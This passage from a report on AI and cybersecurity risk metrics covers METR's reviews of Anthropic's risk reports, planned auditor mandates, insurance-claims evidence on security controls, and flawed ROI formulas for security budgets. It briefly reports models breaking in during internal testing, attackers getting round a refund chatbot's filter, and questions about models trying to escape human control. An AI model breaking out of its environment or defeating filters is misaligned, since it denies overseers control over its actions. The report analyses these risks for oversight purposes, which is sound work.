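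The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version, which contains examples that the company withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since it argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Even so, the public version made the company look better to readers than the full one would have.

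The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they did not check the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a published review harder to interpret, because readers never learn about reviews that a company has blocked. Still, a company that meant to suppress criticism would probably not have allowed this review to be published.

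Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can no longer veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic writes that evaluators need independence and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Accenture meets the independence standard less clearly than METR because it has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. A firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on that income, but readers of its evaluations should know that it is also Anthropic's business partner.

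Giving a reviewer more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Companies could include a similar table when they shorten their own reports, so that readers know what kind of information is missing.

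A threshold can also hide a close result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of the August report describe AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research. The public version puts the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

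The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to faster progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

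Outside review can also improve a company's own figures before the reviewer publishes any findings, because the company has to put its records in order first. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in by its models while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### Auditors by the end of 2026

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Cotra (2026) doubts that audits can achieve much yet. She points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She thinks both are needed before it makes sense to talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

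Her objection is strongest for ratings such as "low" and weaker for the simpler metrics. If a company states that it reviewed 128 of the 160 AI systems in its inventory before launch, an auditor can ask for the list, check the review dates and search for systems missing from the inventory. The auditor would not have to decide how dangerous the models are.

The US government is nevertheless pressing ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House announced a timetable for six companies, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026):

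| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |

Internal controls are the checks a company uses to make sure that its staff follow its rules and its records are accurate. For AI security, they could include a rule that no system launches without a completed review, and a log of those reviews as proof. The auditors' job will depend heavily on how specific the standards are. If a standard requires "appropriate testing", each company would have to define the term itself. The six companies' auditors would all have the same thing to check if the standard fixed the scope, the formula and the records to keep.

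The companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may have to adjust the contracts afterwards. The timetable covers only six companies, so a bank or retailer that builds its chatbot on one of their models will still decide for itself which figures its board sees.

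## Do better figures go with fewer incidents, and can companies be compared?

An auditor can check a company's claim that it reviewed 80 percent of its AI systems before launch. It is much harder to show that this company will have fewer incidents than one that reviewed 50 percent, and no published study of AI systems seems to have tested this. In ordinary cybersecurity, insurers and academics have compared companies' controls with their losses. Some controls go with fewer incidents, but the link depends heavily on how a company applies them.

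### Evidence from insurance claims

The insurance broker Marsh asks its clients hundreds of questions about their security. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), analysts matched the answers with a year of US claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. They turned each answer into a yes or a no and calculated a ratio for each control:

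ratio = incident rate of companies without the control ÷ incident rate of companies with it

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control reported incidents twice as often. These were some of the strongest results:

| Control | Companies that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (tools that enforce secure settings on the company's systems) | 96% | 5.58 |
| Managing administrator rights on employees' computers | 35% | 2.92 |
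| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Fake phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but only 4 percent of companies said they lacked it. In a sample of 1,000 companies, if 19 of the 960 with hardening (2 percent) reported an incident, four or five incidents among the other 40 would produce a ratio of about 5.58. Two incidents would produce a ratio of about 2.5.

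The patching question is about a company's target, not how fast it patches. Oddly, a seven-day target has a ratio of only 1.57 for critical flaws, the most dangerous kind, but 2.19 for high-severity ones. Companies that aim to fix even the less dangerous flaws within a week may be better run in general, in which case the 2.19 partly reflects their other strengths.

Companies that required multi-factor authentication (MFA), meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, for remote logins, administrators and critical data had a ratio of 1.44, or about 31 percent fewer incidents. But for MFA on administrator access, taken alone, the ratio was 0.85, so companies with this protection reported incidents slightly more often. Marsh McLennan interprets this as no discernible effect. The protection itself is unlikely to cause incidents, but companies that use it may be larger or more attractive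 to attackers, and the analysts looked at each control in isolation.

### From having a control to using it well

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) comes closer to testing a coverage rate. It covers endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of computers with EDR went with a further 10 percent drop in the likelihood of a breach. If those drops compound, a company with full coverage would be about 34 percent less likely to have a breach than one with none (1 − 0.9^4).

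How companies used the tools also mattered. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), companies that set EDR to block attacks had even fewer breaches, and realistic, up-to-date staff training mattered more than the number of sessions. Nearly every company now has some form of MFA, so having it no longer distinguishes them much, but companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than those with other kinds. AI reviews could likewise become so common that only their quality distinguishes companies.

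In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) looked for patterns across 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, that compared real organisations' controls with outcomes such as insurance claims, infected devices or the cost of a breach. Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a network an attacker can reach, was consistently the most effective step, followed by patching quickly. In one insurer's data, companies running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

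MFA again gave mixed results. It cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent in a study of Microsoft accounts, but ranked last among the 11 controls that Woods and Seymour took from Marsh's claims study. They suggest that companies may apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. A supplier's test results for an AI model could easily differ in a similar way from the experience of companies that connect the model to their own tools.

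Few of the 18 studies were designed to test whether a control causes better outcomes, and none was a randomised trial. Most of the industry studies also came from insurers or vendors, and Woods and Seymour have worked for Coalition, an insurer whose data they use. But they find the evidence more believable because it favours careful configuration and patching, which a company's own staff can do, over commercial products.

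Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed attempts between 1981 and 2008 to quantify security. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear" because researchers had seldom tested them against real data. Many researchers had also borrowed assumptions from other fields without checking that they held for security. The claims studies partly address his objection, since they compare controls with actual losses.

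Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues that policymakers still can't tell whether cybersecurity is getting better or worse, or which policies reduce harm most for their cost. In CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, researchers at Indiana University describe "clawing together" any systematic studies they can find. Evidence is thin even for passwords and patches, which companies have managed for decades, so it is not surprising that there is none for AI agents.

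### Does leadership matter more than controls?

*AI risk is not just a technology problem* (Sandle, August 2026) reported new research under a headline with the words "leadership matters more than controls". The research appears to be IANS and Artico Search's survey of 113 CISOs, which came out at the same time and has the same theme. Such a finding could change how boards spend their time, so it matters what the survey measured.

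It measured opinions about present risk and future prospects, which don't depend on how many incidents a company had. A CISO could honestly report low risk even if the company's chatbot had been paying false refunds for weeks without anyone noticing.

The headline also fits only half of the results. As Lagonsin reports, the maturity of a company's AI security programme had the closest link to how exposed CISOs felt now. Leadership was more important for their confidence about the future, along with ownership, budget and staff:

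| What CISOs reported | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ownership of AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| Control of the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| A security team that uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| A fully staffed security team | 41% | 9% |

People with more money and staff may well feel more confident, whether or not they have fewer incidents. In benchmark data that IANS published, 71 percent of organisations had not tested their AI systems at all, so many CISOs were probably judging the risk without any test results.

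There is a little outcome data on leadership in ordinary cybersecurity, and it does not support the idea that leadership matters more than controls. Woods and Seymour describe an IBM study that linked 26 factors to the cost of a data breach. Building security into software development was associated with the largest saving, while board-level oversight ranked 16th and appointing a CISO 18th. However, the study measured costs, not how often breaches happen, and good leaders may be the reason a company adopts the other measures.

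Counts of AI incidents also can't show whether companies with better security figures have fewer incidents. *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. But companies also used far more AI, and journalists paid it more attention. To learn whether controls help, researchers would need to know which controls each affected company had and how many similar companies had no incident.

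### Why correlations mislead

A company that looks harder for incidents finds more of them. Suppose company A has 10 AI incidents in a year and detects nine because it logs everything its agents do, while company B has 20 and detects six. Anyone comparing the published totals would think company B was safer, though it had twice as many incidents. A study of hundreds of such companies could wrongly conclude that logging causes incidents.

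Companies can estimate this bias by staging harmless incidents without warning their security staff. If company B's staff catch 6 of 20 staged incidents, they probably catch about 30 percent of real ones. Six detected real incidents would then suggest about 20 in total (6 ÷ 0.30). The estimate is rough, and it assumes staged incidents are as hard to spot as real ones.

The number of incidents a company has can depend mostly on its size. In one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of internet addresses and domains that web-hosting companies managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, such as phishing sites. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. Incidents also depend on how heavily attackers target a company. Banks, for example, suffer many attacks despite investing heavily in security.

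Organisations with good governance may also be more exposed to AI risk. In a December 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Google Cloud, 46 percent of organisations with comprehensive AI policies were early adopters of AI agents, compared with 12 percent of those still writing their policies. If agents cause more incidents than chatbots, the organisations with the best policies could have the most incidents.

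A control can also be associated with a better outcome that it didn't cause. Among companies hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them, 69 percent of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. MFA doesn't help recover locked files. Woods and Seymour think it may be a sign of a more mature security programme, which also helps a company recover from an attack. A high AI review rate could likewise be a sign of a mature programme rather than the cause of better outcomes. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, that simple statistical relationships of this kind produce spurious results.

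Many incidents are also missing from the data. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) notes that many cyberattacks go unreported and that policyholders may withhold information because it could affect their future premiums or expose them to legal trouble. AI incidents are probably even more likely to go unrecorded, because a company may not recognise an undeserved refund as a security incident.

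A better study would record each company's metrics at the start of a year and count its incidents during that year. If the metrics were recorded after the incidents, a company that tightened its reviews in response to an attack would make reviews look harmful. The researchers would compare companies of similar size that use AI for similar work, and check how thoroughly each one looks for incidents.

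A single company can run its own small experiment. The invented company could give full reviews to 40 randomly chosen systems out of the 80 missing from its inventory, then have outsiders attack all 80. Random choice makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference in successful attacks would be good evidence that the reviews helped. The company could then review the other 40. Waiting for real incidents would take far too long, because if 5 percent of systems had one each year, the company could expect only two a year in each group.

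### When a figure becomes a target

Even a metric that predicts incidents may stop doing so once a bonus depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

The invented company launched 30 AI systems last quarter and reviewed 15 of them. Suppose each review took 40 hours, or 600 hours altogether, and the board now demands a review rate of 100 percent without hiring anyone. The team can comply by spending 20 hours on each system. If every system has one serious flaw, and a full review catches 80 percent of such flaws while a short one catches 30 percent, the effect is:

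| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 15 | 30 |
| Hours per review | 40 | 20 |
| Review rate | 50% | 100% |
| Serious flaws caught | 12 | 9 |

The review rate doubles while the company catches a quarter fewer flaws. The reported rate is accurate, but a board that saw only that figure would think the team had done well. Reporting the hours spent per review, or retesting a few randomly chosen approved systems, would expose the problem.

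Response times are just as easy to distort. Suppose an attacker spends 40 hours finding new ways past the refund chatbot's filter. Staff could log this as one incident that took 40 hours to contain. But if their target is eight hours, they have a reason to add a filter after four hours, close the ticket and open another when the attacker returns. Four such tickets would count as four incidents, each contained in four hours and within the target. The company can prevent this by treating repeats of the same attack within 30 days as one incident and measuring containment time from the first appearance.

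A target can also waste the effort of staff who follow it honestly. A rule to patch every vulnerability within a set number of days makes staff spend time on the vulnerabilities that attackers never exploit, which Woods and Seymour put at about 95 percent of the total. Similarly, a deadline for closing every red-team finding would make staff spend as much time stopping a chatbot from writing rude poems as stopping it from paying out money.

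### Different roles and different businesses

Comparing companies is harder still, because many AI systems involve more than one company. The supplier of the refund chatbot's model decides how to train it against prompt injection, while the company that deploys the chatbot decides what it may read and how much it may pay out. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a similar division in Microsoft's revised internal standard, which has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, and for Microsoft's role as builder or deployer.

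Incident counts also depend on whether a company supplies the AI model or uses it. If attackers exploit one flaw in a popular model at 500 companies, the supplier might record one incident while its customers record a total of 500. A supplier that counted each affected customer would also report 500. Adding the suppliers' and customers' figures would count the same events twice.

A company's mix of systems can change its figures even if its practices are the same as everyone else's. Suppose a bank and a retailer each have 100 AI systems, and both review 90 percent of their high-risk systems and 40 percent of their low-risk ones:

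| | High-risk systems reviewed | Low-risk systems reviewed | Overall review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| Retailer | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50% |

The bank looks far more careful only because a larger share of its systems are high-risk. Statisticians adjust for age when they compare death rates in a retirement town and a university town for the same reason. A similar adjustment, which assumes that each company has equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk systems, gives both a rate of 65 percent. It works only if the bank and the retailer mean the same thing by "high-risk".

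### Common reporting schemes

Several schemes ask companies to report on AI or security in a common form. Few of them give outsiders numbers that they can compare:

| Scheme | What is the same for everyone | What readers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | The questions | Headings and some yes-or-no answers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Requirements for managing AI | Who has a certificate and what it covers |
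| Insurers' questionnaires | One insurer's or broker's questions | Numbers, but only for whoever holds the data |
| Security ratings | One firm's scans and scoring | Numbers from that firm, mainly about ordinary security |
| AILuminate | Test prompts and grading | Grades for AI models, not for companies |

The Hiroshima framework is a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of a G7 initiative, and the OECD publishes companies' answers. One question is whether a company uses quantitative or qualitative risk metrics, and with what caveats. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers that valid ways to evaluate generative AI are "nascent and rapidly evolving" and that many popular benchmarks translate poorly to real settings. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers by naming risks the company tests for, such as offensive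 cybersecurity and persuasion, and describing its rewards for people who report flaws.

Both answers are informative, but neither includes a test result, so a reader can't use them to tell whose systems are more secure. Both companies also answered yes when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks. Those answers can be compared directly, but they don't distinguish the two companies.

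An informal task force led by the OECD has since developed version 2.0 of the framework. Microsoft contributed to the work and says the aim is to make reports more interoperable across organisations and countries. That could save companies from writing the same answer several times, but their numbers would be comparable only if the framework also set formulas, such as one for the review rate of high-risk systems.

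Certificates are easier to compare, but they contain less information. Microsoft has ISO/IEC 42001 certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot, and a customer can check whether a rival product has it. But because the standard lets each company choose its own metrics, the certificate doesn't show which product better resists prompt injection.

Insurers can check the answers to their questionnaires against claims, an advantage the other schemes lack. However, applicants have a reason to answer yes, and outsiders don't see the individual answers. None of the 12 areas of security that Marsh McLennan treated as key in 2023 is specific to AI. Pain and Romanosky report that insurers still struggle to tell companies apart by risk, partly because they can see little of their clients' internal security. An investor reading annual reports is unlikely to do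 better than insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a client.

Security-ratings firms scan companies' systems from the internet rather than rely on self-reported answers. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not, and found 14 measures from the ratings firm Bitsight that correlated with incidents. Woods and Seymour report that Bitsight's overall score predicted claims best, followed by patching speed. Ratings are therefore the best-supported way to compare companies' ordinary security, although a study using a rival firm's scores ranked the predictors differently.

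Security ratings miss a large part of the risk from AI systems. A scan can find an outdated mail server, but it can't detect that a chatbot has permission to pay refunds without approval, so a company could earn an excellent rating and still lose money through its chatbot. An article published by Lawfare set out to define a "transparent, accurate, scalable and generally agreed upon" measure of security performance, and nothing close to that exists for AI systems.

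AILuminate, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, comes closest to a shared measurement for AI. Google, a founding member, says it has more than 24,000 test prompts, some hidden from developers, and a common grading scale. Microsoft is helping MLCommons expand the benchmark to cover areas such as resistance to jailbreaks. AILuminate's grades apply to models under test conditions, so they don't cover the tools and permissions a company adds.

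Microsoft calls the lack of consistent measurement a major gap and, as Lagonsin reports, argues that nobody can properly assess progress if every organisation measures AI risks differently. The company is right, and its own transparency report is an example, because it gives the number of reviews but not the total number of launches. Microsoft could publish that total without a new benchmark or an international task force.

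## How are the figures used to justify security budgets?

CISOs have no studies linking AI controls to fewer incidents, so they usually justify budget requests with one of three other arguments: the company has a gap in its coverage, it spends less than its peers, or a new control would prevent losses larger than its cost. Only the third argument compares a control's cost with its benefit, and it depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

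### A gap in coverage

At the invented company, only 48 of the 240 AI systems that the scan found have a current security review. If each review takes 40 hours, reviewing the other 192 would take 7,680 hours, or nearly five people working for a year. The CISO can therefore ask for five reviewers and show what they would do.

This request is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether closing the gap is worth the price. If only 30 of the 192 systems can pay out money or read customer records, one reviewer could cover those 30 in 1,200 hours, which is less than a working year. The other four reviewers would spend their time on systems that can do much less damage.

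### What other companies spend

Research firms sell or publish budget comparisons for this purpose. IANS's *The Latest Security Budget Trends & Benchmarks* (2025) offers CISOs data to "justify budget and headcount requests". A CISO whose company spends less than the average can present the difference as a shortfall.

The size of the shortfall depends on which average the CISO picks. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) covers more than 200 CISOs in retail and hospitality, whose companies spent an average of 0.75 percent of revenue on security, up from 0.57 percent. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) gives two more averages from the same benchmark: IT spending was 3.9 percent of revenue, and security was 5.8 percent of the IT budget. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, these lead to very different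 budgets:

- 0.75 percent of revenue is $7.5 million.
- 5.8 percent of an average IT budget of $39 million is about $2.3 million.

A few companies that spend a very large share of their revenue on security could raise the first average without changing the second much, and some CISOs may have answered only one of the questions. Either way, a CISO could use one benchmark to defend a request three times as large as the other would support.

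Peer comparisons can also raise spending without any change in risk. Suppose four companies spend 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 percent of revenue on security, an average of 0.7. If the lower two raise their budgets to the average and the others keep theirs the same, the new average is 0.8, and the lower two are below it again.

### The loss a control would prevent

An estimate of avoided loss uses two formulas:

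expected annual loss = yearly probability of an incident × cost of the incident

return on security investment = (reduction in expected annual loss − yearly cost of the control) ÷ yearly cost of the control

Suppose the invented company's AI assistants can read customer records, and the CISO thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year of a leak that would cost $4 million. A monitoring tool for $100,000 a year would cut that chance to 6 percent. The second column of the table shows the result if the true probabilities are half as large.

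| | CISO's estimate | If the true probabilities are half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the tool | 10% | 5% |
| Probability with the tool | 6% | 3% |
| Expected annual loss without the tool | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected annual loss with the tool | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Loss avoided each year | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Return on $100,000 | 60% | −20% |

The tool removes 40 percent of the risk in both columns, but it pays for itself in only one. The company can't tell from its own history which column is right, because ten years without a leak would be unsurprising in either case. The chance of that is 35 percent if the yearly risk is 10 percent, and 60 percent if it is 5 percent.

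### The Gordon-Loeb limit

Extra spending on security usually buys less and less protection. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out what this implies for budgets in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In one of the two families of curves they studied, each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability of a loss by the same proportion:

net benefit = E × (1 − e^(−kz)) − z

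- E is the expected annual loss if the company spends nothing.
- z is the amount it spends.
- k measures how quickly spending reduces the probability.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The net benefit is largest when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when spending is z = ln(kE) ÷ k. As a share of the expected loss E, this spending is ln(kE) ÷ (kE), which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, no matter how well the spending works. Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for their other family of curves.

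If the expected loss is $400,000, the spending ceiling is about $147,000, which is enough for the $100,000 tool. If the true probability is 5 percent, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and the ceiling to about $74,000, so the tool costs too much.

The best amount to spend can be far below the ceiling. If $100,000 cuts the probability by 40 percent and other spending follows the same curve, the company should spend about $140,000 when the starting probability is 10 percent. At 5 percent, the best amount is only about $4,000, because even the first dollar prevents just $1.02 of expected loss. A twofold error in the probability can therefore change the best budget more than thirtyfold.

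The 37 percent rule also depends on the shape of the curve. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other curves consistent with the model's general assumptions can justify spending up to half of the expected loss. Some AI controls may not follow a smooth curve. Limiting the refund chatbot to the customer's own orders might cost very little and stop most false refunds, while expensive filters could achieve little. The ceiling covers everything the company spends to prevent a particular loss, so a CISO can't apply it separately to each of three $100,000 tools.

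### Rare and severe losses

A single probability and a single cost leave out how much losses vary. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that the risk specialist Jack Jones developed and the standards body The Open Group publishes, works with ranges instead:

1. Analysts describe one kind of loss, such as an AI assistant leaking customer records.
2. They estimate how often attackers will try in a year and what share of attempts will succeed, each as a range.
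3. They estimate the direct costs, such as investigating the leak, and the costs that may follow from other people's reactions, such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers.
4. A computer draws values from these ranges for thousands of imaginary years and adds up the loss in each.

The average over all those years is the expected annual loss. If the computer simulates 10,000 years, the loss that it reaches or exceeds in 100 of them is the "one-in-100-year" loss. The two can differ enormously, as they do for four risks that all have an expected annual loss of $400,000:

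| Risk | Expected annual loss | One-in-100-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refund frauds of $40,000 each, ten a year on average | $400,000 | About $720,000 |
| A $4 million leak, 10% a year | $400,000 | $4 million |
| A $40 million leak, 1% a year | $400,000 | $40 million |
| An $80 million leak, 0.5% a year | $400,000 | $0 |

A company with $20 million in reserve could survive the frauds and the $4 million leak but not the larger leaks. A board that saw only the expected loss would have no reason to treat the four differently. Kovrr's *Reporting AI Risk to the Board* (2026) recommends showing the average loss for budgeting and the one-in-100-year loss for decisions on insurance and resilience. The advice is sound, though Kovrr sells software that calculates both figures.

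The last row of the table shows that a single figure for severe losses may not be enough either. The $80 million leak is so rare that it doesn't appear in the one-in-100-year loss. A company can avoid this by reporting several figures, such as the losses it would expect to reach once in 20, 100 and 250 years.

Simulation can't supply knowledge that the analysts lack. A company has years of records to base its ranges on for ordinary refund fraud, but it may have none for an agent that leaks customer data. In that case the ranges are guesses, and a chart from 10,000 simulated years will make them look much more certain than they are.

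### A formula with no probability

Some vendors offer CISOs a quicker way to get a figure in dollars. Nakash (2026), in *CISO Board Report Template*, argues that boards ignore counts such as "47 new AI tools" and act on sums of money. Nakash co-founded Reco, which sells software for finding shadow AI. His template is a set of instructions that a CISO fills in and pastes into a chatbot, which then writes the board report. It contains these two formulas:

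AI exposure = records accessible × $160, plus $670,000 if shadow AI is present

ROI = (exposure before − exposure after) ÷ investment

The first formula gives the cost of losing every record that the AI tools can reach. It includes no probability, so the result assumes that this loss is certain. The second formula divides the drop in this cost by the price of the product, without first subtracting the price from it.

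Suppose the invented company's AI assistants can reach 25,000 customer records, which at $160 each makes an exposure of $4 million. A $100,000 tool puts 10,000 of those records out of reach, and the exposure falls by $1.6 million. The same purchase then has three possible returns:

| Method | Yearly benefit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reco's template | $1.6 million | "16x" |
| Expected loss, 10% chance of a leak | $160,000 | 60% |
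| Expected loss, 5% chance of a leak | $80,000 | −20% |

Nakash's example of a good request is a "$180K investment, 40x ROI". The investment would have to remove $7.2 million of exposure to earn that return, which is easy when every accessible record counts as exposure. If the chance of losing those records were 2 percent a year, the expected annual saving would be $144,000, less than the product's $180,000 cost.

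Nakash is right that "47 new AI tools" gives a board little to decide on. But a director who hears "$8.4 million in exposure" will probably compare it with other sums in the budget, most of which are money the company expects to spend or earn. That comparison isn't valid unless the CISO also estimates how likely the loss is.

### What IBM measured

Nakash takes both of his dollar figures from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which is also the source of the 241-day average for finding and containing a breach. The $160 figure is the average cost per compromised record of customers' personal information. The researchers excluded very small and very large breaches, so those in the study ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records.

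IBM says that using its overall cost per record to estimate the cost of a breach of millions of records is "not consistent with this research". If a company's AI tools can reach 5 million customer records, the template gives an exposure of $800 million, but a breach of that size would be 44 times as large as any IBM studied.

The cost of a breach probably rises much more slowly than the number of records lost, since a company needs one investigation and one legal team whether it loses 50,000 records or 500,000. Verizon's 2015 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which drew on insurance claims, estimated that a breach with ten times as many records cost less than three times as much.

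BigID (2025), another vendor, applies the $160 per record to a breach of 50,000 records and writes that the "direct losses" can easily exceed $8 million. A breach of that size is within IBM's range, but IBM's figure also includes indirect costs, such as the estimated value of lost customers, so it is wrong to call the total "direct losses".

The $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between two groups of companies that had all suffered a breach. The average was $4.74 million at companies with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with a low level or none. Nakash's template adds the full $670,000 whenever any shadow AI is present, although IBM counts companies with a low level in the lower-cost group. The companies with a high level may also have been larger or less well run, which could account for part of the difference.

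IBM itself has described this figure loosely. Its article *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), which has nearly the same title as the study, states that high levels of shadow AI added $670,000 "to the global average breach cost". But the global average was $4.44 million, only $300,000 below the average for the high group. In the study, IBM also puts the added cost of a breach that involved shadow AI at about $200,000. A CISO could therefore cite IBM for an added cost of $670,000, $300,000 or about $200,000.

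### The 2026 values

IBM's next study covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the new figures:

| Figure | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Cost per customer record | $160 | $192 |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
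| Organisations with a shadow-AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Gap between high and low levels of shadow AI | $670,000 | Not found |

Breaches involving shadow AI now cost $400,000 more than the overall average, compared with about $190,000 more a year earlier. Web searches found no 2026 counterpart to the $670,000 figure. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the cost of shadow-AI incidents as "$5.39 million versus $4.63 million". The $760,000 difference is a change between two years and two samples, so it doesn't show how much shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach, though readers could easily mistake it for that.

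If the invented company assumed $192 per record instead of $160, its exposure would rise from $4 million to $4.8 million even though its security had not changed. Kovrr advises companies to record which version of a model produced each figure, so that directors can tell whether a figure changed because of the method or the risk.

IBM also publishes average costs for attacks on AI, such as $5.89 million for incidents involving prompt injection (*AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). That average may come from very few cases. In the 2025 study, about 78 organisations had a breach of an AI model or application, and about 13 of them (17 percent) reported prompt injection. About 126 organisations had such breaches in the 2026 study, so the number that suffered prompt injection is probably still small.

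The studies also measure how 30 factors are associated with higher or lower breach costs. In 2025, 21 factors, from encryption to appointing a CISO, were associated with lower costs. As ComplexDiscovery points out, IBM measured each factor in isolation, so nobody should add up the savings or treat them as proven effects. CISOs may still be tempted to add them up. The total is almost $3.8 million, which would imply that a company with all 21 factors could expect to pay less than $700,000 for a breach that costs $4.44 million on average.

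SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calls IBM's study "the report that security teams quietly use to justify next year's budget". It recommends comparing the price of AI-based defences with the saving on breach costs, which were nearly $2 million lower at companies that used these defences extensively. But a company would save that money only if it had a breach. If the chance of a breach is 10 percent a year, the expected saving is about $193,000 a year, even if the defences caused the whole difference.

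### Why loss surveys run high

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) why surveys tend to overstate cybercrime losses. Most respondents lose little or nothing and a few lose a great deal, so the average depends on a handful of unverified answers. Errors in those answers don't cancel out, because a reported loss can be far too high but can't fall below zero.

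Suppose 500 companies each lost $20,000. If one adds three zeros by mistake and reports $20 million, the average reported loss triples to about $60,000. If it drops three zeros and reports $20, the average falls by only $40.

Extrapolating survey answers to a whole country multiplies any errors in them. In an example from Florêncio and Herley, one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000. Applied to 200 million adults, that single answer adds $10 billion to the national estimate. People who have lost money may also be more willing to take part in such a survey, which would raise the average further.

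Even accurate data can give a misleading average. The economist Sasha Romanosky found in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016) that a typical incident cost a company less than $200,000, while the average was several million dollars because of a few enormous cases. A CISO who uses the average to estimate the cost of a typical incident will overstate that cost many times over.

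IBM's study avoids some of these problems. The researchers held about six interviews per organisation and left out the largest breaches, so one extreme answer matters less. But they estimated costs from the interviews rather than from financial records. They also did not choose the organisations at random, and IBM warns that margins of error can't be calculated for the results. Leaving out the largest breaches would lower the average and leaving out the smallest would raise it, so it is unclear whether the average is too high or too low. IBM, like other security vendors, benefits from high figures.

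### What companies spend on AI security

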